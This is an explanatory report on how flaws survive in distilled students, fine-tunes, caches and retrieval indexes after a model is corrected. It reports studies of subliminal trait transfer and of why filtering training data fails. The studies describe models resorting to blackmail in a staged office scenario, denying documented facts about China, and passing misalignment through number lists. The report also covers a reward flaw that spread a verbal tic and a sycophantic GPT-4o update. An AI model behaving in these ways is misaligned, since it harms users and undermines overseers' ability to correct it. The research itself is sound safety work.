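# How flawed AI behaviour persists in derived models, caches and retrieval indexes after the original model is corrected

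## What a derived copy is and why a correction does not reach it

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, computing each piece from the text before it and from its *weights*, the learned numbers inside the model. A *flaw* is an incorrect, unsafe or unwanted behaviour that the model's developer has tried to correct, and a *correction* is any change meant to remove it. A *derived copy* is anything made from a model's weights or outputs that keeps working without consulting the original, such as a smaller model trained on its answers, an altered version of its weights, or a store of text it generated. People may already have made derived copies by the time the developer corrects the original. The correction does not by itself change those copies, so a flaw can stay in use long after the developer regards it as fixed.

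Suppose an online shop gives refunds for 30 days after purchase, but its support assistant, which runs on a language model, tells customers they have 60. The shop's developers notice the error, train the model further, and put the new weights into service on Monday. The model now gives the right rule when a customer asks it directly. On Friday, three customers still get the answer "60 days". The first is using the shop's phone app, which runs a small model trained in the spring on the assistant's answers. The second typed a common question into the website, which returned a stored answer. The third asked the corrected assistant itself, whose software searched a collection of help articles and found a summary that the model had generated before Monday.

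### How developers make a model, and what others make from it

Developers build a model in stages (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). In pre-training, a learning algorithm runs the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights where it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further, using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses example prompts paired with the answers the model should give. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, the developer's software scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each complete response is called a *rollout*, and developers often reuse rollouts as training data.

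Anyone who has a model's weights can make new models from them. A *fine-tune* is a model made by training an existing model's weights further. Some developers leave the existing weights unchanged and train only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that changes how the base model behaves. Merging combines the weights of several models with the same structure, for instance by averaging them. Subtracting one version's weights from another's gives a *diff vector*, which a developer can add to a third model. A *quantised copy* stores the weights at lower precision, say 4 bits per number instead of 16, and so needs about a quarter of the memory.

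In *distillation*, a developer collects answers from one model, the *teacher*, and trains another, the *student*, to imitate them. This requires no access to the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights, usually fewer, and they need not correspond to the teacher's. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

The product that people use contains more than a model. An instruction prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation to steer the answers. An output filter is a separate program that checks answers and blocks unwanted ones. A *response cache* stores earlier answers. Modular's *Prefix caching* describes it as a database of full questions and answers that immediately returns a stored answer when someone asks an identical or similar question. A *KV cache* stores the intermediate results (keys and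 values) that the model computed while reading a text, so that the model need not process the same opening twice. It holds no answers, so the model must still generate a new response each time, as OpenAI notes in its guide to prompt caching.

A *retrieval index* is a searchable store of texts that a model is given material from when it answers. The search uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. An agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) may also keep a *memory*, which consists of notes from earlier work that its software gives it later.

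### Which corrections reach which copies

A correction reaches a copy only if the copy uses the corrected part when it runs. To answer a customer, the shop's assistant loads a file of weights, takes in the instruction prompt and the question, may add passages from the index, and passes the result through a filter. A change to any of these can affect the next answer. The phone app loads a different file of weights, which the developers' work on Monday did not change.

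Corrections come in four common forms. One is new weights, which take effect wherever the developer runs the model. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI made a comparable repair on its own servers, fixing an image-encoding bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images (*Changelog*, 2026). The fix applied to later requests but could not change results that customers had already saved, so OpenAI advised them to rerun their evaluations and retry the affected workflows.

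Some customers do not receive new weights even though they call the developer's servers directly. OpenAI offers names such as "chat-latest", which it regularly points at a newer model, and dated snapshots, which stay fixed. A thread on the company's forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes its reasoning from 2023: a new version may do worse at some tasks, so customers can stay with the one they have tested. Fixed snapshots are sensible engineering, but they also keep flaws in service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5. A snapshot is an old version of the original, not a derived copy, but correcting a newer version does not change it either.

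A new system prompt affects only the conversations that begin with it. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company updates the prompt in its Claude apps to improve responses, and that these updates "do not apply to the Claude API", which other firms' software uses to call the model. A flaw corrected through the apps' prompt can therefore persist when the same weights are used through the API.

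An output filter blocks bad answers without changing the model, and it works only on answers that pass through it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the model's weights can trivially switch such a filter off.

A rollback returns a model to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which outside evaluation found to be excessively sycophantic and to encourage self-harm. OpenAI reverted to the previous version, which it could do because it hosted the model, whereas nobody can recall weights already released for download. But a rollback, like an update to new weights, does not change anything made from the bad version while it was in service.

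The table shows whether each of these four corrections reaches each of six kinds of copy. "If shared" means the copy still uses the original's prompt or filter. "If keyed" means the cache stores each answer under the exact model version and prompt that produced it.

| Derived copy | New weights | New instruction prompt | Output filter | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | No | If shared | If shared | No |
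| Fine-tune | No | If shared | If shared | No |
| Quantised copy | No | If shared | If shared | No |
| Response cache | If keyed | If keyed | If shared | If keyed |
| Retrieval index | No | No | Answer only | No |
| Agent memory | No | No | Answer only | No |

The cache row depends on what the cache uses as a key to look up answers. IBM's *What is Prompt Caching?* notes that the key can include the model name and the system prompt (the instruction prompt) along with the question. If the shop's cache does this, Monday's new version number produces a key that matches no stored answer, so the question goes to the corrected model. If the key contains only the question, the cache keeps returning "60 days" until that answer expires or someone deletes it. The same happens if the key identifies the model by a moving name like "chat-latest", which stays the same when the model behind it changes. The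 filter helps only if it checks answers after the cache returns them.

With the index and the agent's memory, the corrected model does run, but its input includes the wrong summary, presented as though it were shop policy. If the instruction prompt states the 30-day rule, the model receives both the right statement and the wrong one. A filter can block the final answer, but the summary stays in the index or memory. Adapters are an exception among fine-tunes. If an adapter's owner loads it on top of the new base weights, it does run with the correction, though it wasn't trained for that base.

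Wherever the table has "No", someone must apply the correction by hand. Evidence from open-source software suggests that this often does not happen. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched for users of 16,977 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that a public database had flagged as unsafe. They found that at least one project referenced 3,757 of the models (22.1%), with over 21,000 mentions across more than 5,000 code repositories. They also found 419 fine-tunes made from flagged models. The faults were mainly in security, such as files that can run hostile code when a program loads them. A mention in code does not prove that anyone still runs the model. The study therefore shows how many references remain despite a public warning, but it does not directly measure whether flawed answers persist.

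Corrections fail to reach derived copies partly because projects are slow to replace the models they use. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 release-to-release steps, about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries, and they tended to add models without removing old ones. Ordinary software also has ways to pass on fixes and check origins, such as version numbers with an agreed meaning and signed statements of where a component came from. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), these do not transfer to AI systems.

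### Copied weights, imitated outputs, stored outputs

A flaw persists by one of three routes, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

Fine-tunes, merged models and quantised copies carry the flaw in their copied weights. Suppose a partner firm took the shop's flawed weights, W, and trained them further to handle French, producing W + d. On Monday the shop replaced W with W + c, where c is the correction. The partner still runs W + d, which does not include c. Because both models started from W, their weights correspond position by position, so the partner can try adding c to get W + d + c, but it would have to test whether the result behaves well. The partner can also repeat the French training on W + c, but that training may undo the correction. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) analyses mathematically what happens when one developer builds a constraint into a model and another fine-tunes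 it. The fine-tuned model does not necessarily inherit the constraint and can even reverse it, although the constraint still limits how well the second developer can meet its own aims. A partner who rebuilds from corrected weights therefore has to test the refund rule again.

The phone app's model, the student, learned the flaw by imitating the original model's outputs. If the student has fewer weights in a different arrangement, the correction c can't be added to them because its values have no matching positions. Deleting the bad examples from the student's training set doesn't remove the flaw either, because training has already changed its weights. The developers have to train the student further or make a new one from clean examples.

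The cached answer and the indexed summary are outputs stored as plain text, so further training does not change them. Someone has to delete or regenerate each one, which takes little effort once it has been found.

An error can also pass from one route to another. If the assistant reads the old summary on Friday and answers "60 days", the cache may store that answer. If the developers then train a new student on the week's conversations, that student learns the wrong rule, even though it was trained entirely after the correction. The developers can avoid this by clearing the stored text before they collect new training data.

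### The same flaw with another cause

A system can give the wrong rule without having got it from the shop's assistant. Suppose a price-comparison site has a chatbot from another company, and it too says 60 days. The shop did allow 60 days until last year, its old terms are still online, and the chatbot's search finds them. This is a new occurrence of the flaw with an independent cause. The flaw has persisted from the assistant only if the system would not give the wrong rule had the assistant always given the right one. That is true of the app, the cache and the index, but not of the chatbot. The shop has to take down the old page to correct the chatbot, because repairing every copy of its own model would not change what the chatbot tells people.

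The two are easy to confuse, because models from different makers often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. A tempting wrong answer can therefore produce matching errors in unrelated models.

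Very high agreement between two models suggests a link more strongly, but does not prove one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% that guessing would give. Two Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, agreed 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. There may be an undisclosed one, and the high agreement gives an investigator a reason to look for it.

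Better evidence comes from where and when the flaw appears. A flaw concentrated in one part of a system points to a cause inside it. OpenAI used this reasoning in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) to rule out a general internet trend as the cause of its models' frequent use of creature words. Dates also help if someone has kept or can reconstruct the model's *lineage*, the record of which model was derived from which. If the phone app's model dates from the spring and the assistant first gave the answer "60 days" in the summer, the app did not get the error from the assistant.

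## How distilled students inherit a teacher's flaws, and why filtering often fails

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures, usually as metaphors. OpenAI published an account of the cause on 29 April 2026. The habit did little harm, but the account traces a flaw in deployed products from a training mistake to a later model whose training data already contained examples of it.

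OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin" after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include it. Use of the word had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and most mentions came from "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose, whose instruction prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

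The cause was a score that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. OpenAI didn't realise that the score also rewarded mentions of creatures such as goblins. When it compared responses to the same tasks with and without creature words, the score tended to be higher for those with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

The reward applied only to conversations that began with the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in conversations without it. Both kinds of conversation run on the same weights, so training on one can change the other. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some rewarded responses mentioned goblins, so the model's rollouts came to mention them more often. Developers then used rollouts as examples in SFT, which made the model still more likely to produce the word. SFT adjusts the weights to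 raise the probability of each successive word in the example answer. It treats all the words alike, so if a good explanation of compound interest mentions a goblin, the model learns the mention along with the explanation.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training examples with creature words. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and a search of its SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model used these words more than GPT-5.4 did.

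OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures when they tested the model in Codex, the company's coding agent. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to the instruction prompt, which left the habit in the model's weights. The line, first reported by Wired and reprinted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who want the model to keep mentioning them.

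OpenAI's evidence for the loop is circumstantial. The company found creature words in the SFT data and more creature words in the model's output, but it did not report training a second GPT-5.5 on clean data for comparison. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much of the habit came through reused rollouts and how much came directly from the reward. OpenAI also gave no figures for how well the filter worked. This flaw was unusually easy to search for because it consisted of particular words, yet it took further investigation to identify "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", and most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

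Reused rollouts can also bring back behaviour that the teacher no longer has. Training a student on rollouts saved from the teacher's reinforcement learning takes less compute than generating new answers. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) points out that such a student imitates a mixture of the teacher's successive versions, not just the final one as in ordinary distillation. Keeping only rollouts with correct answers does not solve this, because an early version may get the answer right and still lack behaviour that the teacher learned later. If a developer corrected a flaw during the teacher's training, rollouts saved before the correction may still show it.

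### Tracing a trait to the teacher's answers

In June 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported that an obvious remedy, deleting examples of the flaw from the training data before training the student, often works surprisingly poorly. Its post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, is an informal research update with preliminary results from controlled training runs rather than a deployed product.

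The Google DeepMind team concentrated on SFT because of its own earlier experiment. It had applied only SFT to pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the versions that Google sells. The two sets scored very similarly on a range of safety tests. For Gemini, then, most of the behaviour that matters for safety seems to come from pre-training and SFT, with reinforcement learning adding little. The team does not claim this for other developers' models, and OpenAI's goblins, which began with a reward, suggest that it would be wrong to assume it.

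To find out which part of SFT causes a given trait, the team used a method it calls post-training diffing, which requires one training pipeline that produces the trait and one that does not. The team used Google's pipeline for Gemini 3 Flash and the pipeline for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The two differ in the pre-trained model, the SFT prompts, and the answers to those prompts. The team swapped these components one at a time to see which swap made the trait disappear.

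The team first trained the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on Olmo's prompts and Olmo's answers. A trait that remains after this training probably comes from pre-training or from situations that neither pipeline's prompts cover. Next, the team kept Olmo's prompts but used answers from a Gemini model. If a trait is absent after the first run and present after the second, Gemini's answers must be responsible, since nothing else changed.

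The team drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's SFT data and used four sets of answers to them. One set was the answers already in that data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The team generated the other three with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. It then trained Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set and tested the resulting students for three traits, using another model to grade the responses. The table compares two of these students with a Gemini 3 Flash trained with Google's own SFT.

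| Trait | How the team measured it | Student of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Student of Olmo's original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date confusion | Share of responses that doubt it is really 2026, over 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026 | Trait persists | Trait does not persist |
| Blackmail | Share of responses that resort to blackmail in a staged office scenario | Trait persists | Trait does not persist |
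| Negative emotion | Intensity from 0 to 10 when the user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong | Trait weaker | Trait weaker, to a similar degree |

Date confusion and blackmail depended mainly on which model had written the answers. The students of Kimi and GLM tended to score higher on a trait when their teacher did, which supports this. However, the students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail. A developer who measures a flaw in the teacher therefore can't assume that the student will have it to the same or a lesser degree.

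Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Google's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. Pre-training seems to matter too, because an Olmo model trained on Olmo's answers scored well below the Gemini model trained on the same answers. The team did not establish what in Google's SFT data raises the score. The prompts may not specify how the model should react to repeated criticism, or some may draw frustrated answers from the teacher.

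In the blackmail test, which Anthropic designed and the team modified, the model handles a company's email and learns of an affair that it could use as leverage. Google DeepMind calls the scenario highly contrived. Olmo 3 probably passes only because it isn't capable enough to see the opportunity, so Gemini students trained on its data might have overlooked it too. They did notice it slightly less often than the other Gemini students, but when they noticed it, they were the least likely to use it. Training on Olmo's data therefore affected what the students chose to do as well as what they noticed.

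### Deleting the examples and replacing them

To find out which of the 10,000 answers were responsible, the team first mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random in different proportions. Date confusion rose smoothly as the share of Gemini answers grew. Blackmail rose faster and less evenly, so a smaller share of Gemini answers was enough to produce it.

The team then picked out prompts by content. In 734 cases, Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date, and in 540 cases one of the two involved roleplay. For each of these groups the team trained several students:

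- With Gemini's answers on the chosen prompts and Olmo's on all the others, the student had the trait. The date prompts produced date confusion and the roleplay prompts produced blackmail.
- With Olmo's answers on the chosen prompts and Gemini's on all the others, the student did not have the trait.
- With the chosen prompts deleted and Gemini's answers on all the others, the student had the trait almost as strongly as if the team had deleted nothing.

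The second and third students both trained on Gemini's answers to about nine thousand prompts. They differ only in their training on the other 5% to 7% or so, which are the prompts most closely connected with the trait. One student trained on a different model's answers to those prompts, and the other didn't train on those prompts at all.

After deletion, the student generalises from the remaining examples, which all come from the same teacher. Replacement shows the student another way to behave in the situations where the trait would appear. The result also shows that the deleted answers were not the only source of the trait, since deleting them would otherwise have removed it. Gemini's other answers can produce date confusion on their own if nothing in the training data contradicts them.

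The shop's phone app, whose model learned the wrong refund rule from the shop's assistant, shows how this could happen. Suppose the developers delete every training conversation that contains "60 days" and retrain the app's model. The remaining data may still include a customer who bought a kettle six weeks ago and was told to send it back for a refund. A student could pick up a longer refund period from a few such cases without ever reading the number. A rule that appears only in the deleted conversations would presumably disappear with them. If the developers instead keep the refund questions and write answers with the 30-day rule, the student learns the right rule directly. The Google DeepMind experiments tested general tendencies, not single facts like this one, so the kettle is only an illustration.

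Google DeepMind acknowledges that replacement is also a stronger intervention than deletion. It changes the student more per example, so part of its advantage may come from the new answers training against the trait. That isn't a problem for a developer who wants to remove a flaw, but it is for a researcher trying to find the flaw's source, because replacement can suppress a trait that came from elsewhere in the data.

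The developer still has to find the right prompts. Apart from dates and roleplay, the team tried prompts that either model refused to answer (210), refusals within WildGuardMix, a set of safety prompts (89), and prompts on which either model mentioned that it might be in a simulation (2,327). Almost all of these affected blackmail, but none affected date confusion more than a random selection of the same size would have. Gemini's answers to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, were enough to increase blackmail. The team guesses that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play roles, and that the student inherits this inclination. Someone searching the training data for blackmail would be unlikely to pick out ordinary roleplay.

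### A replication with open models

Few researchers can repeat an experiment that needs the pre-trained version of Gemini. Arthur Conmy, working independently at the time, built a cheaper version from models anyone can download, and published his code and the trained weights. His write-up is also an informal research post. He generated answers to 20,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT distribution and trained an adapter on each student. For one trait, the teacher's answers cost about $3 and a training run about $30. In all his main experiments, the teacher and the student came from different developers.

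In the blackmail test, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of his version of the office scenario. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger model that already worked as a chat assistant. The student blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs (4.7%) before distillation and 116 of 450 (25.8%) afterwards. The rate after distillation ranged from 21% to 31% across three training runs.

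Conmy then identified 844 prompts related to roleplay, 4.2% of the total. Deleting them did not reduce the student's blackmail rate, which was 26.2%. When he kept the prompts but had another model, Qwen3.5-9B, rewrite the answers, the rate fell to 8.7%, removing about four-fifths of the increase that distillation had caused. This was still about four times the rate of Qwen3.5-9B itself, which blackmailed in 3 of 150 runs.

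Conmy also studied false statements about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts covered by the test questions. The student, a small pre-trained Meta model called Llama-3.2-3B, denied about 1% before further training. Conmy used a classifier to remove every example that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, but after distillation the student still denied about 35% of the facts.

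The classifier had found only 4 such examples among the 20,000, so a filter for the subject had almost nothing to remove. Conmy mentions early follow-up work by other researchers which suggests that more general political content may be responsible, in which case the filter covered too narrow a subject.

To correct the student, he wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the training data. The rate of false denials rose to 48% when Qwen3.5-9B supplied the answers, but fell to about 5% when the answers came from Gemma 3 27B, which is honest on these questions. Unlike in the blackmail experiment, he kept all the original examples. The additions increased the data by 3%, yet they influenced the student's answers about China more than the original examples did.

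A third test, on negative emotion, was a stricter test of filtering. Conmy trained a student from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a pre-trained model, on answers from Gemma 3 27B, which tends to write despairing replies when users keep telling it that it is wrong. A grading model removed the 1,011 examples it flagged for any trace of negative emotion. The student's average negative-emotion score was then 0.68 on the 10-point scale. Removing all 1,988 examples flagged by any of several grading passes lowered the score only to 0.63, and the results of individual training runs overlapped. Both students scored clearly higher than one taught by a Llama model. The scores are low, however, and come largely from mild remarks that the grader rated 1 or 2.

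In this experiment, the student's negative emotion depended on the teacher, whereas in Google DeepMind's it hardly did. The two experiments are not directly comparable because they used different teachers and students, and Conmy deliberately chose a teacher with an extreme form of the trait. The Gemini student also started from a pre-trained model that already seems to lean towards the trait, which could hide a modest effect of the teacher.

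### When a trait does not pass on

Some of Conmy's attempts failed. Two smaller students that he trained on Gemma's answers rarely or never blackmailed. Qwen3.5-9B-Base did so in 0% to 1% of runs, with 90 runs per condition. Llama-3.2-3B did so in at most 1 of 30 runs, about the same as without training. He attributes the Llama result to the model's size, because nearly half of its responses to the scenario broke down into gibberish. If a student can't follow the scenario, the test can't show whether it inherited a tendency to blackmail. The Qwen result is harder to explain, since that student engaged with the scenario and dismissed the emails about the affair as personal.

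The company CTGT has reported a different kind of failure, in which a student did not inherit its teacher's censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a student distilled from a DeepSeek model. When asked about the Uyghurs, the student said that evidence shows the Chinese state held them in "internment-type facilities". According to CTGT's own announcement, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, the student was GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the experiment was designed to resemble the tasks of a working product.

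Differences in the students' prior training may explain why this result seems to contradict Conmy's. GPT-OSS's developer had fully trained it as an assistant before CTGT began, so it already had a way of answering political questions. Conmy's Llama student had only been pre-trained and took its whole manner of answering from Qwen. But prior training does not always protect a student. Nemotron had also been trained as an assistant and still picked up blackmail from Gemma. The prompts also differed, and a narrow set of working tasks may show the student less of its teacher's general behaviour. Neither study varied these factors separately. Still, CTGT's finding shows that developers should test a student for its teacher's flaw before assuming the student has inherited it.

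### Why the remaining examples still carry the trait

Researchers have offered several explanations for the failure of filtering, and the experiments count against some of them.

The simplest explanation is that mild examples of the trait escape the filter. Each is too faint for a grader to flag, but together they teach the student the tendency, which then appears more strongly under the right conditions. The link between roleplay and blackmail fits this explanation, and so does Conmy's suspicion about general political content. The explanation could still hold even though his stricter filter for negative emotion doubled the number of deletions and hardly helped. Nearly all of the additional examples it deleted were borderline cases, and even fainter ones may have remained.

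Other work suggests that graders can miss such traces. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) examined datasets that carry a planted bias from one family of models to another, even after filters have removed every mention of it. Filters based on word patterns and on language models had not reliably removed the bias. Simple text embeddings could still be used to match the datasets to their biases, and even to discover the subject of a bias from scratch, so the text must contain some statistical trace of it. However, recognising that a whole dataset leans towards something is easier than deciding which examples to delete, and the biases in this study were artificial.

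A second explanation is that the student in effect works out what sort of assistant would have given all the answers it is shown, and takes on that character. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, and SFT narrows these to one assistant. If the assistant that best fits Gemini's answers also doubts the date, the student will doubt the date, even if no example does. Deleting the date prompts changes little, because the other nine thousand answers still fit the same character. Replacing the date examples helps because the new ones contradict that character.

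Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, which Google DeepMind reads as mild support for this idea. The evidence goes against two simpler versions of it. If the student had become more or less like Gemini overall, all three traits should have risen and fallen together, and they did not. Conmy tested whether his student behaved like Gemma because it identified itself as Gemma. He removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names and trained the student again. It no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it expressed just as much negative emotion. Neither post rules out that a student could infer a character from the style of the answers without attaching a name to it.

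Underspecified prompts are a third possible explanation. If no SFT example covers a situation, the student falls back on behaviour learned in pre-training, and deleting examples can't fill the gap. This may explain negative emotion in Gemini. It does not explain date confusion or blackmail, because those experiments kept the pre-trained model and the prompts the same and changed only the answers. Pre-training had not fixed these two traits permanently either, since switching to Olmo's answers removed them.

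Whether better filtering would help depends on how the student picks up the flaw. If it learns from mild examples of the flaw, a better detector could make filtering work. If it infers a character from everything it reads, no detector will find the examples responsible, because each is harmless by itself. Supplying better answers helps in either case, so it is the safer choice for a developer who does not know the mechanism. However, it requires a teacher without the flaw, and that teacher may have other flaws that the student can learn. The developer also needs a good guess about which prompts to answer again, or must pay for a corrected teacher to answer them all.

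Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The effect is strongest when teacher and student started from the same weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not, which Google DeepMind takes as evidence against this explanation. Conmy argues the same about his pairs of unrelated models. The argument is good but not conclusive, because *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found the effect between different model families, though it was much weaker. When the two models do share starting weights, there may be no specific training examples that carry the flaw and could be filtered out. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) suggests that imitation may move the student's weights towards the teacher's, and so transfer behaviour that the training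 text never expresses.

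## Transfer through data unrelated to the flaw

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on those lists. The copy came to prefer owls too. The evidence for this effect comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers deliberately planted the trait, not from deployed products.

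### The number experiment

Cloud and colleagues made each teacher from an existing model, either by adding an instruction prompt or by training it further. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers, and a program discarded every answer that did not fit a strict format, so no words could reach the student. The student started as the original model, without the prompt. The team trained it on the remaining sequences and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" A control student was trained the same way on numbers from the original model, which had no instruction about animals. The team needed this control to separate the teacher's influence from the side effects of training a chat model on numbers.

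Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the peer-reviewed version of the study, reports that with GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. The trait also passed to the student when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, one inclined to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on open models. After training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, up from 0%. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose only to 0.6%.

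A student may also inherit part of its teacher's flaw. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests, trained students on their answers to harmless prompts, and tested the students on 100 harmful requests. The weakest Qwen2.5-7B teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of the requests, its student to 60%, and a control student to 6%. Less of the flaw passed on in Llama-2-7B. A teacher that failed on 45% of the requests produced a student that failed on 5%, close to the control's 2%, while a teacher that failed on 94% produced a student that failed on 25%. A moderate flaw in the teacher may therefore disappear in one model family and survive in another. The students were trained on ordinary prose, which can contain more visible hints of the flaw than numbers can.

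Transfer through numbers depends on what the two models have in common. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to a starting point the two probably share. The version published in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states the condition as "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

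*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit with a skill. A Qwen3.6 student became better at counting letters by training on its teacher's answers to general instructions. In one set-up it reached 59.8% accuracy, 32.5 points above the original model. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

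A developer may meet this condition by building successive versions of a product from one pre-trained model. Training on old rollouts could then bring back a flaw even if the examples are unrelated to it.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one small step of training the student to imitate the teacher moves it towards the teacher, whatever the inputs. A simple version of the argument uses squared error.

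Let W be the shared starting weights and W + D the teacher's weights, where D is small. Write f(W) for the list of numbers that the model outputs on the training inputs. Let J be the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Then, for small D,

f(W + D) ≈ f(W) + JD.

The student starts at W, and training reduces half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Gradient descent moves the weights against the slope of this error. At W the slope is Jᵀ(f(W) − f(W + D)), which is approximately −JᵀJD. With a step size η, the student's first step is therefore

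ηJᵀJD.

To check whether this step goes towards the teacher, take its inner product with D, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A positive answer means that the two point at least partly the same way:

D · ηJᵀJD = η‖JD‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative. This one is zero only if JD is zero, which means the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for these inputs.

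The inputs affect J, but they cannot make the result negative. A model uses the same weights to write numbers and to talk about animals, so a change that makes it favour owls also slightly shifts the numbers it writes. To reproduce that shift, the student adjusts the weights that influence the numbers, which moves its weights part of the way along the teacher's change. A student with different starting weights may need quite different adjustments to reproduce the same numbers, and those would not necessarily make it favour owls.

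Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. The teacher's a has risen by 0.1, so its number output has also risen by 0.1. The student is trained only on that output. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights equally, by 0.05 each if the step closes the gap. The student's preference for owls therefore rises by 0.05, half as much as the teacher's.

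The proof concerns weights, and a model can move towards the teacher's weights without moving towards its behaviour. For example, if the liking for owls were a − 2b, the same step would lower it by 0.05. The guarantee extends to behaviour if D is one small gradient step towards the trait, because D then points in the direction that reduces the error on that trait fastest, but real teachers are trained over many steps.

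Real students do too, and each later step starts with a new J and new weights. Zhang and Chen examined this gap in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), using small conventional and quantum image classifiers. They trained a conventional teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it six extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights learned to recognise digits nearly as well as the teacher by imitating only those six outputs on random noise. But as they moved the teacher further from its starting weights, the student's accuracy first rose and then fell.

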